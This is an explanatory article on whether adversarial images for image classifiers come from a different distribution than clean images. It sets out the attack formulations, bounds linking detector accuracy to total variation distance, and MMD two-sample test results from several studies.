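# Do adversarial examples come from a different distribution than clean images?

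## What does it mean to say that adversarial examples come from a different distribution?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make an image classifier give it the wrong label. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces. The classifier labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern of noise, with a strength of 0.007, makes it label the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks and named it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They produced such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

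This is puzzling because the same networks label nearly all ordinary test images correctly. One long-standing explanation is that the altered images are a different kind of data from the images the networks were trained on. Some recent work treats this as settled. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a paper on defending classifiers, starts from "the fact that clean and adversarial data are from different distributions". But "from different distributions" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

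### How an attack finds its image

A classifier takes the pixel values x of an image and computes a score for each class; the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the correct label y scores badly. An attack leaves θ alone and changes the image instead. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

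max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in an allowed set.

The allowed set usually contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The largest change to any one pixel value is called the L∞ distance, and a typical budget for colour photographs is 8/255 of the brightness range. Some attacks instead use the Euclidean distance (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0). In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) count an attack as successful if the classifier labelled the original image correctly but gives a different label to a new image that lies within ε of it and has valid pixel values.

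Finding the exact maximum is hard for a deep network, so practical attacks approximate it. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of that sort and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
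- C&W, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs two self-tuning versions of PGD together with two unrelated attacks, FAB and Square Attack.

### Distribution, density, support, manifold

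A photograph with only two pixels can be plotted as a point in a square, with one pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Neighbouring pixels in real scenes tend to be about equally bright, so real photographs cluster along the diagonal that runs from black to white. The distribution of photographs describes how likely a camera is to produce a picture in any given part of the square. Its density at a point measures how concentrated pictures are there, so it is high on the diagonal and low to either side. Its support is the region where the density is above zero. The diagonal itself is the data manifold, a one-dimensional line inside a two-dimensional space.

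Real images have far more dimensions. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images, is a point in a 784-dimensional space. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), describes the usual assumption that most points in such a space are not valid images and that the interesting ones lie on a collection of thin manifolds. Moving along one manifold might rotate a digit, while moving to another might turn it into a different digit. Nobody has a formula for the density of natural images, so researchers have to use a model, which may be wrong, to estimate whether a given picture is "improbable".

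Machine learning also relies on the assumption that training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. A high test score is evidence of accuracy only on that distribution. The distribution-shift hypothesis is appealing because, if adversarial images come from a different distribution, a classifier's errors on them don't contradict its high test score.

### An attack turns one distribution into another

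Call the distribution of clean images P. An attack takes each clean image x and returns an altered image x*. Applied to everything that P produces, it yields a new distribution, Q. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, work this out for an ideal attack that always finds the worst image within the budget. Their map sends the pair (x, y) to (x*, y), so the picture changes and the correct label stays. Two results follow in a few lines. The classifier's average loss under attack on P equals its ordinary average loss on Q, since Q simply is the distribution of attacked images. And Q lies within ε of P in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the images of one distribution, on average, to turn it into the other. (Moving each x to its own x* is one way of doing this, and no image travels further than ε.)

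Theoretical work models the attacker in two ways. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) distinguishes an attacker who shifts individual data points from one who shifts the whole distribution. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves that, with a suitable transport distance, training against an attacker who shifts points is equivalent to training against one who shifts the distribution.

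However, two distributions can be easy to tell apart even when the Wasserstein distance between them is small. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel value, which allows 256 brightness levels. Suppose someone shifts every pixel value towards mid-grey by 0.001 of the range. No shifted image can match an 8-bit image, so the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event) is 1, the maximum. Yet nobody would see the change, and there is no particular reason to expect it to cause a classifier to make mistakes.

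Tu and colleagues point out that Q also depends on the classifier, because the worst image for one network need not be the worst for another. With practical attacks, Q depends on the choice of attack and on ε too. Even fixing all three may not determine a single altered image for each clean one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached similar loss values, but the high-loss images lay far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. So there is no single adversarial distribution. A difference measured for FGSM at one budget on one network applies to that Q and may not carry over to C&W images.

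### Three claims under one name

The set-level claim is that Q differs from P. It concerns whole collections of images, and a statistical test on two large enough batches can support it. Some authors hold that it is true by definition, since a classifier that is usually right on P is always wrong on successful adversarial examples. It is also a modest claim. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks with such tests, warns that they check whether two distributions are equal, not whether anyone attacked the images, so a harmless change in the data can also trigger them.

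The single-image claim is the stronger claim that each adversarial image, taken alone, lies where natural images are rare or absent. In the two-pixel square, such an image would be visibly off the diagonal.

The explanatory claim is about causes. It holds that classifiers fail on adversarial images because those images lie outside the training distribution.

A toy example shows how the set-level claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose an image is a single number between 0 and 1, its brightness, and all values are equally common. Images of 0.5 and above are truly "bright" and the rest are "dark", but the classifier has learned the boundary slightly wrong and answers "bright" only from 0.6 upwards. An attacker who can change each image by at most 0.1 takes the images between 0.6 and 0.7, which the classifier labels correctly, and darkens each by 0.1. The altered images lie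 between 0.5 and 0.6, so they are still truly bright, but the classifier labels them all "dark".

The adversarial images all fall in an interval that holds a tenth of the clean ones, so the total variation distance is 0.9 and a modest batch is enough to detect the attack. The set-level claim is therefore true. The single-image claim is false, because clean images are just as common between 0.5 and 0.6 as anywhere else. The explanatory claim is also false, because the error comes from a misplaced boundary and the classifier makes the same mistake on every clean image in that interval.

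The set-level claim also depends on which images Q includes. Adding the images that the attacker left unchanged would lower the total variation distance in this example from 0.9 to 0.1.

Leaving the training distribution does not automatically cause errors. Random noise also moves images away from the clean distribution, and Szegedy and colleagues compared it with adversarial perturbations on MNIST. One small network misclassified 100% of adversarial images with an average distortion of 0.058, but 0% of images with random noise at a larger distortion of 0.1. The errors depend heavily on the direction of the change, which an explanation based only on distance from the training data leaves out.

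### The early proposals, 2013 to 2016

The hypothesis goes back to the first paper on adversarial examples, in which Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They suggested that the set of such images might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so that one lies close to almost every test image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their true sign and rational numbers by the opposite sign. It is almost never wrong on numbers picked at random, but there is an error arbitrarily close to every number. The analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would behave this way, and the 2013 paper offered it only as a possible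 explanation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the average size of a weight is m, the total shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel moves by only ε. With 784 pixels and an ε of 0.25, the total shifts by 196m. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. When they followed a network's output along the FGSM direction, the errors filled long unbroken stretches, which does not look like scattered pockets. These stretches also helped explain why an image made to fool one network often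 fools another.

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the distribution-shift idea despite this change of explanation. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village that works on natural data but is a façade at points of low probability. Both papers assumed that adversarial images are improbable, and neither estimated how probable they are.

Tanay and Griffin objected that a linear classifier's sum on the clean image also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side and found that the change needed to fool a linear classifier was just as visible as before. They also built a pair of image classes on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) adds evidence against the linear explanation, reporting that networks behave less linearly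 along FGSM directions than along random ones.

They proposed that the classifier's decision boundary lies close to the data manifold, tilted against it. Suppose that all real photographs from the two-pixel camera lie exactly on the diagonal, and that they count as "bright" above 0.5. A sensible classifier labels a photograph "bright" if the sum of its two pixels exceeds 1. A tilted classifier does so if 31 times the first pixel minus 29 times the second exceeds 1. The two agree everywhere on the diagonal, so no test on real photographs can tell them apart. Now take the photograph (0.8, 0.8). To fool the sensible classifier, an attacker has to darken both pixels by 0.3, which really does make the picture dark. The tilted classifier stops labeling it "bright" at (0.79, 0.81), a change of 0.01 to each pixel.

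Here the single-image claim is true, and the explanatory claim has some merit, since the training data gave the classifier no examples off the diagonal to learn from. But the mirror-image point (0.81, 0.79) is just as far off the diagonal, and the tilted classifier labels it correctly. To predict the mistake, we need to know how the classifier is tilted as well as that the point is off the diagonal.

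All three proposals were early and rested on analogies, linear models and small experiments. A later account attributes the errors to faint patterns that do predict the label, and it does not require the images to be improbable. In a 2018 survey, Serban and colleagues listed the different-distribution hypothesis as one conjecture among many and judged that no study had yet shown that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

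### How researchers score a detector

Much of the evidence since then comes from detectors, procedures that label an image, or a set of images, as clean or adversarial. A typical detector computes a suspicion score for each image and flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so papers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

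In the one-number example, a detector that flags everything from 0.5 to 0.6 has a true-positive rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.95. Every adversarial image in the example lies where clean images are as common as anywhere else, although many readers would take the AUROC as proof that the adversarial images lie away from the clean ones.

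## What can a detector's accuracy show about two distributions?

A detector's AUROC of 0.95 proves that the adversarial images differ, as a set, from the clean ones, but it doesn't show where the adversarial images lie. The proof takes a few lines and also quantifies the difference.

### From accuracy to total variation distance

A detector that answers yes or no divides the space of images into two regions. Call A the region where it answers "adversarial". Its true-positive rate is Q(A), the probability that the adversarial distribution gives to A, and its false-positive rate is P(A). With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images,

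accuracy = ½·Q(A) + ½·(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½·(Q(A) − P(A)).

The largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take is the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. This is 50% when the distributions are identical, 75% when TV is 0.5 and 100% when TV is 1. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, in order to check whether two road tests of self-driving cars encountered the same kind of traffic. In the one-number example, TV was 0.9, so the best possible accuracy is 95%, which a detector achieves by flagging everything from 0.5 to 0.6.

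The equal numbers of clean and adversarial images matter because, if only one image in a hundred were adversarial, a detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate without distinguishing the two kinds. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both zero, so the difference between them is zero. That difference doesn't depend on the mix of images, and for every detector it is at most TV, so measuring it gives a lower bound on how far apart the two distributions are.

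A detector's accuracy has to be measured on images that weren't used to build it, since a large network can memorise its training images and so separate two samples from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the standard procedure, which is to label the two samples 0 and 1, shuffle them together, split the result in two, train a classifier on one part and use its accuracy on the other as the test statistic. If the distributions are the same, this accuracy should be near 50%.

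Chance still affects a detector's measured accuracy, and Lu and colleagues give a margin for it. Suppose a detector reaches 80% accuracy on 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial held-out images. By their formula, its true accuracy is at least 77.3%, with 95% confidence, so TV is at least 0.545.

Papers that report only the AUROC allow a similar inference. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which is about telling machine-written text from human text, uses the bound

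AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A detector's AUROC gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions: TV ≥ 1 − √(2·(1 − AUROC)). An AUROC of 0.95 means the TV is at least 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.99 means it is at least 0.86.

A higher score would not establish the single-image claim either. If the attacker in the one-number example darkens each image only as far as necessary, so that all of them land between 0.599 and 0.6, a detector that flags this range reaches an AUROC of 0.9995. Its false-positive rate is low because few clean images fall in such a small range, but a low rate alone does not show that none do.

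### Why a failed detector proves nothing

A detector's accuracy gives only a lower bound on total variation distance (TV), so low accuracy doesn't show that two distributions are close. A detector may score 50% because the distributions are identical or because the detector is bad. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) states that a detector's TV estimate falls below the true TV by twice the detector's excess error, which is its error minus that of the best possible detector. A detector whose error is five percentage points above the best possible understates TV by 0.10.

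In a simulation, Lu and colleagues showed that a classifier's accuracy can underestimate the total variation (TV) distance between two distributions. They took numbers from a known distribution and replaced 10% of them with values clustered around 2. The true TV was a little under 0.1, but their nearest-neighbour classifier reached an accuracy of 53.1%, which corresponds to a TV of only 0.062.

Sometimes the threshold is at fault. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, compared 10,000 points from a 12-dimensional Gaussian with 10,000 points from a nearly identical distribution, in which 1% of the points came from a shifted cluster. They trained a random forest, a common type of classifier, to estimate the probability that a point came from the second distribution. With the usual cut-off of 0.5 it flagged 4,879 points of the first sample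 and 4,850 of the second, which is no better than guessing (p = 0.65). With a cut-off of 0.7, the same forest flagged 13 points of the first sample and 75 of the second, and p fell to 0.0009. So the forest's scores had contained the evidence all along. (Trying many cut-offs and reporting the best one would inflate the result, and Michel and Näf propose an estimator that corrects for this.)

An earlier report found that one common statistical test missed the difference between clean and adversarial photographs, which some people saw as evidence that the distributions were the same. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the test missed the difference, then detected it with a better version of the same test.

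### Why batches are easier than single images

Now give the detector n images at once, either all clean or all adversarial, and let it give one verdict on the whole batch. If the images are independent, the formulas above still hold, but the relevant distance is the TV between batches. This distance grows with n. *PacGAN* (2017), a paper on training image generators, proves that the largest value it can reach is

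1 − (1 − TV)^n.

If the TV is 0.05, no detector can judge a single image with more than 52.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. For batches of 50 images, the distance is at most 1 − 0.95^50, or about 0.92, which would allow an accuracy of up to 96%.

A detector can reach the bound. Suppose 5% of adversarial images contain a mark that never occurs in clean ones, and the rest are indistinguishable from clean images. The detector only has to search each batch for the mark, which appears in a batch of 50 adversarial images with probability 0.92.

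But 0.92 is a ceiling, and the actual distance can be much lower. If some feature appears in 47.5% of clean images and 52.5% of adversarial ones, TV is again 0.05, but no single image is decisive, so the detector has to count how many images in the batch have the feature. A result in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) implies that the distance between batches of 50 is at most 0.5 in this case, so the best accuracy is at most 75%. The batch size a detector needs also depends on the form of the difference. According to *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018), it ranges from the order of 1/TV to the order of 1/TV², which for a TV of 0.05 means roughly 20 to 400 images, up to constant factors. An exact answer requires knowing both distributions, though *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a simple formula that is correct up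 to constants.

The bound can also be used in reverse, to infer a minimum TV for single images from a result on batches. If a test flags 95% of adversarial batches of 50 and only 5% of clean ones, the TV between batches is at least 0.9. This guarantees a TV of only 0.045 for single images, since 1 − 0.955^50 is about 0.9. A test can therefore do well on batches even if adversarial images are nearly impossible to pick out one at a time.

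Large enough batches will reveal any difference, because the distance between batches approaches 1 whenever the two distributions are not exactly equal. Michel and Näf repeat the statistician Jerome Friedman's warning that two real samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution. With enough data, a flexible enough classifier will always find a difference. They therefore recommend reporting a lower bound on TV along with the test result.

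A defender has the opposite problem, since real traffic rarely comes in entirely adversarial batches. If a fraction f of incoming images are adversarial and the rest are clean, the TV between incoming and clean images is f times the TV between adversarial and clean images. If 5% of incoming images are adversarial, a TV of 0.9 drops to 0.045.

### Differences in features and differences in images

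Many detectors work on features that a network computes from the image, often the penultimate-layer features, which are the values just before the final decision. If these features have different distributions for clean and adversarial images, the images must have different distributions too, because any region of feature space that separates the two kinds corresponds to a region of image space that separates them equally well. Michel and Näf start from the fact that the total variation distance between the two distributions can shrink from images to features but cannot grow.

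Two sets of images can have different distributions even when their features have the same distribution, because features discard information. Suppose the only feature of the photographs from the two-pixel camera, which all lie on the diagonal, is the sum of the two pixels. Brightening the first pixel of every photograph by 0.01 and darkening the second by 0.01 leaves every sum unchanged, so the features have identical distributions. But every altered photograph is off the diagonal, so the TV between the two sets of images is 1. A finding that adversarial and clean images have the same features at some layer is therefore little evidence that the images themselves have the same distribution.

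Detectors often do better on features than on pixels, even though features can only lose information. This is possible because TV describes what an ideal detector could do, while real detectors have limited data and a limited range of rules. A network can turn a faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels into a large change in a few numbers, which makes the difference easier to find without increasing TV.

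### Detectable shifts and harmful shifts

A shift can be easy to detect without causing any errors, and a harmful shift can be hard to detect. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that images have only two dimensions and that the images of one class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with unit variance in every direction. The classifier's boundary is a straight line 1 unit from the class mean, which is on the correct side. The classifier misclassifies an image from this class when it falls more than 1 unit from the mean in the direction of the boundary, which happens 15.9% of the time.

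If all images of this class move d units in the same direction, the best detector for two such Gaussians has its boundary halfway between the old and new means and flags everything on the new mean's side. Its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

| Shift of the class | Classifier's error | TV | Best detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
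| None | 15.9% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 unit towards the boundary | 50% | 0.38 | 69.1% |
| 6 units parallel to the boundary | 15.9% | 0.997 | 99.9% |

The small move more than triples the classifier's error, yet even the best possible detector is wrong about nearly a third of individual images. A detector can identify the large move almost perfectly, although that move doesn't increase the classifier's error.

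People who monitor deployed models know that a detectable shift may be harmless. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shifts, notes that data shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, since a model that separates its classes widely can still work after the data shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a monitor for models of tabular data because tests that ignore the labels also react to shifts that leave accuracy intact. To judge whether a detected shift is harmful, *Failing Loudly* proposes obtaining correct labels for the images that the detector most confidently assigns to the new distribution and checking whether the classifier gets them wrong.

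If every image has a single correct label, a shift from P to Q cannot raise a classifier's error by more than TV, because the images it gets wrong form a region whose probability differs between P and Q by at most TV. In the table, the error rises by 34 percentage points, which is within the limit set by a TV of 0.38. An attack that raises a classifier's error from 5% to 100% must produce a TV of at least 0.95.

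### The selection problem

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) based their case on the argument that the set-level claim is true by definition. They accepted that an adversarial image of a given class still belongs to the real distribution of that class. But they reasoned that it could not follow the distribution the classifier had learned, because then the classifier would label it correctly.

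However, the argument applies equally well to ordinary mistakes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of clean test images. Each of those images is in-distribution by construction, because it is unaltered and came from the same camera and collection process as the rest. As a set, though, the misclassified images all lie in a region that holds only 5% of clean images, so the TV between them and the full test set is 0.95, the same as for the attack that always succeeds. The ideal detector, which flags exactly the images that the classifier gets wrong, is 97.5% accurate. TV rises as the classifier improves, reaching 0.99 at an error rate of 1%.

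This difference comes from selecting images by the classifier's errors, not from the images themselves. Any set of adversarial examples that includes only successful attacks is selected the same way, so a TV of 0.95 is not evidence that an attack has moved images away from the natural ones.

The ideal detector in this argument needs the correct label of every image, which a real detector doesn't have. If a real detector separates adversarial from clean images, it must be using something else. This may be a trace of the perturbation, or something common to ordinary mistakes, such as low classifier confidence. Testing the detector on misclassified clean images would help to separate these explanations. Keeping failed attacks in the adversarial set also helps, because Q then contains the attack's output for every clean image. If an experiment attacks only images that the classifier labelled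 correctly, the clean images in the comparison should also be ones it labelled correctly.

### What else could explain a high score

Four controls deal with other explanations for a detector's success.

The first is random noise. A detector might react to any change to an image, not just an adversarial one. To test this, researchers can add random noise to the clean images, matching the size of the attack's perturbation by the same measure, and count how many the detector flags. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a baseline of this kind. It measures how strongly a change to the image grows from one stage of a network to the next, and counts the growth as unusual only if it exceeds the average for random crops, horizontal flips and random noise by more than three standard deviations. If a detector flags noisy and adversarial images equally often, the result shows only that altered images differ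 from unaltered ones.

Benign shifts need a separate check because they change the images without adding noise. Grosse and colleagues included some simple ones when they measured how far various manipulations moved handwritten digits from the originals. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from the similarities between images. Two sets of unaltered digits were 0.105 apart. A weak FGSM attack raised the distance to 0.281, but mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, and subsampling them raised it to 2.159. Since mirroring raised the distance more than this attack did, the size of the distance cannot identify attacks. For photographs, a natural control is a newly collected test set of the same kinds of objects.

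Unseen attacks matter because each attack has its own adversarial distribution. A detector trained on FGSM images, for example, can learn to recognise changes of exactly ε, a pattern that C&W images lack. *USAD* says that detectors trained for particular attacks perform poorly on unknown ones, and gives this as a reason to prefer statistical tests. To support a claim about adversarial examples in general, a detector must work on attacks absent from its training data.

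The last control, and the easiest to forget, is to put both kinds of image through the same processing steps in the same order and save them in the same format. Attack software usually computes with fractional pixel values. If nobody rounds them to the levels of an image file, a detector can reach 100% accuracy by looking for the fractions, as it could with the photographs shifted slightly towards mid-grey. Grosse and colleagues met an extreme version of this in a dataset of Android apps, where every feature is either 0 or 1. Two of their attacks produced values in between, and they remarked that detecting those attacks was straightforward. Differences in compression, resizing or cropping can also reveal which images are adversarial. Since rounding or compression can undo a small perturbation, the experimenter then has to check that the processed adversarial images still fool the classifier.

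## Can a statistical test separate a set of adversarial images from a set of clean ones?

The first direct evidence for the set-level claim came from two-sample tests, which compare a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean ones. In 2017, one group reported that such a test could detect adversarial digits, and another found that it missed images produced by a stronger attack. Both groups used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Much of their disagreement stems from how the test measures the similarity of two images.

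### How the MMD test works

An MMD test needs a kernel, a function that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the Euclidean distance between the images. It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls.

The squared MMD between the clean distribution P and the adversarial distribution Q combines three averages:

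MMD² = (average similarity of two clean images) + (average similarity of two adversarial images) − 2 × (average similarity of a clean and an adversarial image).

If P and Q are identical, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The kernel affects how much of the difference between two sets of images shows up in MMD². In the one-number example, clean brightness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the adversarial ones all lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose the kernel divides the range into ten equal bins and returns 1 if two images share a bin and 0 if they don't. Two clean images share a bin with probability 0.1, two adversarial images always do, and a clean and an adversarial image do with probability 0.1. So MMD² is 0.1 + 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.9. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the same images give 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a single bin, all images count as equally similar,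 and MMD² is 0.

A Gaussian kernel never loses a difference completely, because its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But this guarantee concerns exact averages over the whole distributions. A researcher has only a limited number of images and estimates each average from the available pairs, so even two clean batches will usually give a value slightly different from zero. A permutation test checks whether the observed value is larger than chance would explain:

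1. Compute the MMD between the two batches.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them into two new batches of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the new batches, and repeat the shuffle many times, say 199.
4. Count how many of the 200 values, including the original one, are at least as large as the original. That share is the p-value.

If three shuffled values are at least as large as the original, p is 4/200, or 0.02. By convention, researchers reject the idea that the distributions are equal when p is at most 0.05.

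The shuffle works because, if one distribution produced both batches, the original split is like any other random split. Its value then has at most a 5% chance of landing among the ten largest of the 200, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. This holds for any kernel, provided the images are independent of one another. A better kernel improves only the test power, which is how often the test flags batches that come from different distributions.

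### The first results, on handwritten digits

Grosse and colleagues applied an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel to raw pixel values, using 10,000 resamplings per test. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected equality of the two distributions. For clean batches, the test did not reject equality about 95% of the time, as expected.

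They attacked three kinds of classifier trained on MNIST. One attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), picks out the most influential pixels one at a time and changes only those. Decision trees classify by a chain of yes-or-no conditions, and the attack on them changes only the pixels that send the digit down a different branch. The support vector machine in the table is a linear classifier.

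| Attack on MNIST | Typical change | Batch size for confident detection |
|---|---|---|
| On a support vector machine | 0.25 | 10 |
| FGSM on a neural network | up to 0.275 per pixel | 50 |
| JSMA on a neural network | about 16 pixels | 100 |
| On a decision tree | about 1 pixel | not detected, even with 500 |

The paper concludes that as few as 50 misclassified adversarial examples per class are enough to tell them from clean images. Testing class by class reduced the number needed for JSMA from 100 to 50. The paper's text recommends comparing attacked digits with the class the model wrongly assigned to them, but its table shows that on MNIST smaller batches are enough when the digits are compared with their original class. The original class is also the fairer comparison, because an attacked 3 that the model labels "8" still looks like a 3 and would differ from real 8s even if the attack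 had left no trace.

Their argument that adversarial images must differ by definition is subject to the selection problem, and their results show that the test was responding to something other than that difference. The decision tree labelled 67.4% of clean digits correctly. If every attacked digit fooled it, selection alone would make the total variation distance between attacked and clean digits at least 0.67. Yet the MMD test did not detect a difference in 500 such digits. Their measured distance from the training digits was 0.1, compared with 0.105 for unaltered test digits.

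Without the correct labels, the test can only use traces in the pixels, and its success rose roughly with how much of the picture each attack had altered. The FGSM attack in the table used a large perturbation of 0.275, or about 70/255, which is nearly nine times the usual 8/255. On a digit with a plain black background, this leaves obvious grey noise.

### The test that found nothing

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test on images from their own C&W attack, without trying to evade it. They first confirmed that the test found no difference between two batches of clean images. They then found no significant difference between clean images and 100 adversarial ones (p > 0.05). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, they found none even with the entire test set of 10,000 images.

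They called MMD one of the most powerful tests of its kind, and argued that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Failing to reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal does not prove that they are, but it is stronger evidence with a sample as large as 10,000 images.

A pixel-based kernel can miss an adversarial perturbation because the perturbation is small compared with the distance between ordinary images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move it by at most 1.7 in Euclidean distance, while two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 0.25 are about 14 apart. The perturbation has little to do with the second photograph, so it is nearly at a right angle to the line between the two. It therefore increases the distance only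 from 14.0 to 14.1. With a bandwidth of 14, the Gaussian similarity falls from 0.607 to 0.602. Every average in the MMD formula changes by a similarly small amount, while the similarities between ordinary photographs vary far more from pair to pair.

### A better version of the same test

Gao and colleagues reproduced this failure on CIFAR-10 and attributed it to a weak kernel and untuned parameters. They added that the test assumed the images were independent, which adversarial images may not be.

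Only the first two faults can explain the missed detections. The third, dependence between images, tends to make a permutation test raise too many alarms, and the 2017 re-test raised none.

To replace the weak kernel, Gao and colleagues compared images by their penultimate-layer features in the classifier under attack. They had measured the MMD at several layers of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, and found clean and adversarial images furthest apart towards the end of the network. Their kernel is

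k(x, y) = [(1 − c)·s(x, y) + c]·q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images, and c is a number between 0 and 1. Most of the useful information comes from s, while c and q preserve the guarantee that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The method is called SAMMD, for semantic-aware MMD.

The classifier stays fixed, which leaves three numbers to tune: c and the two bandwidths. The obvious approach would be to choose the values that give the largest MMD, but a kernel can produce a large MMD that also fluctuates wildly from batch to batch. Gao and colleagues showed that for large batches, the power depends mainly on

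√n · MMD²/s₁,

where n is the batch size and s₁ measures how much the estimate varies when the distributions really do differ. They therefore tuned the kernel to maximise MMD²/s₁. They did this on one set of images and ran the test on others.

The last change concerns dependence between images. An attacker might make many adversarial images from one photograph, or attack images that the classifier was trained on. Gao and colleagues built a dataset of each kind and measured the dependence within it. At a budget of 8/255, the dependence score was about 2% higher than for clean images, and at 20/255 it was 13% to 14% higher. On both datasets, an ordinary MMD test gave false alarms more often than its intended rate of 5%.

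Their remedy is a method called the wild bootstrap. Instead of shuffling images between batches, it multiplies each image's contribution to the MMD by a random weight, and repeats this many times to find out what values chance would produce. Each weight partly carries over from the one before it, which imitates dependence between neighbouring images:

W(t) = e^(−1/l)·W(t−1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l))·(fresh random number).

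The setting l controls how much of each weight carries over to the next. Gao and colleagues chose 0.2, the value that brought false alarms on clean data closest to 5%. At that value, e^(−1/l) is e^(−5), or 0.007, so each weight keeps less than 1% of the last one and the weights are almost independent. The wild bootstrap therefore did little to model long-range dependence in these experiments.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, sets of 500 images and a budget of 8/255. It covered six attacks: FGSM, PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, Square Attack run on its own, and BIM, which is much like PGD but without the random starting point. Gao and colleagues kept only adversarial images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly. They tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, tested it on 100 other random subsets, and repeated the process 20 times. SAMMD had the highest power of all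 the tests they compared on every attack. It also had the highest power on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on the two attacks they tried on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset. Its false-alarm rates on those two datasets were 5.3% and 4.9%, close to the intended rate.

These experiments settle the narrow dispute by showing that the 2017 re-test missed a real difference, which a better kernel detected. They are less informative about what a defender could do, because the tuning used 500 images from the same attack that the test then had to detect. A defender who has received only 20 suspicious images would not have such a set for tuning.

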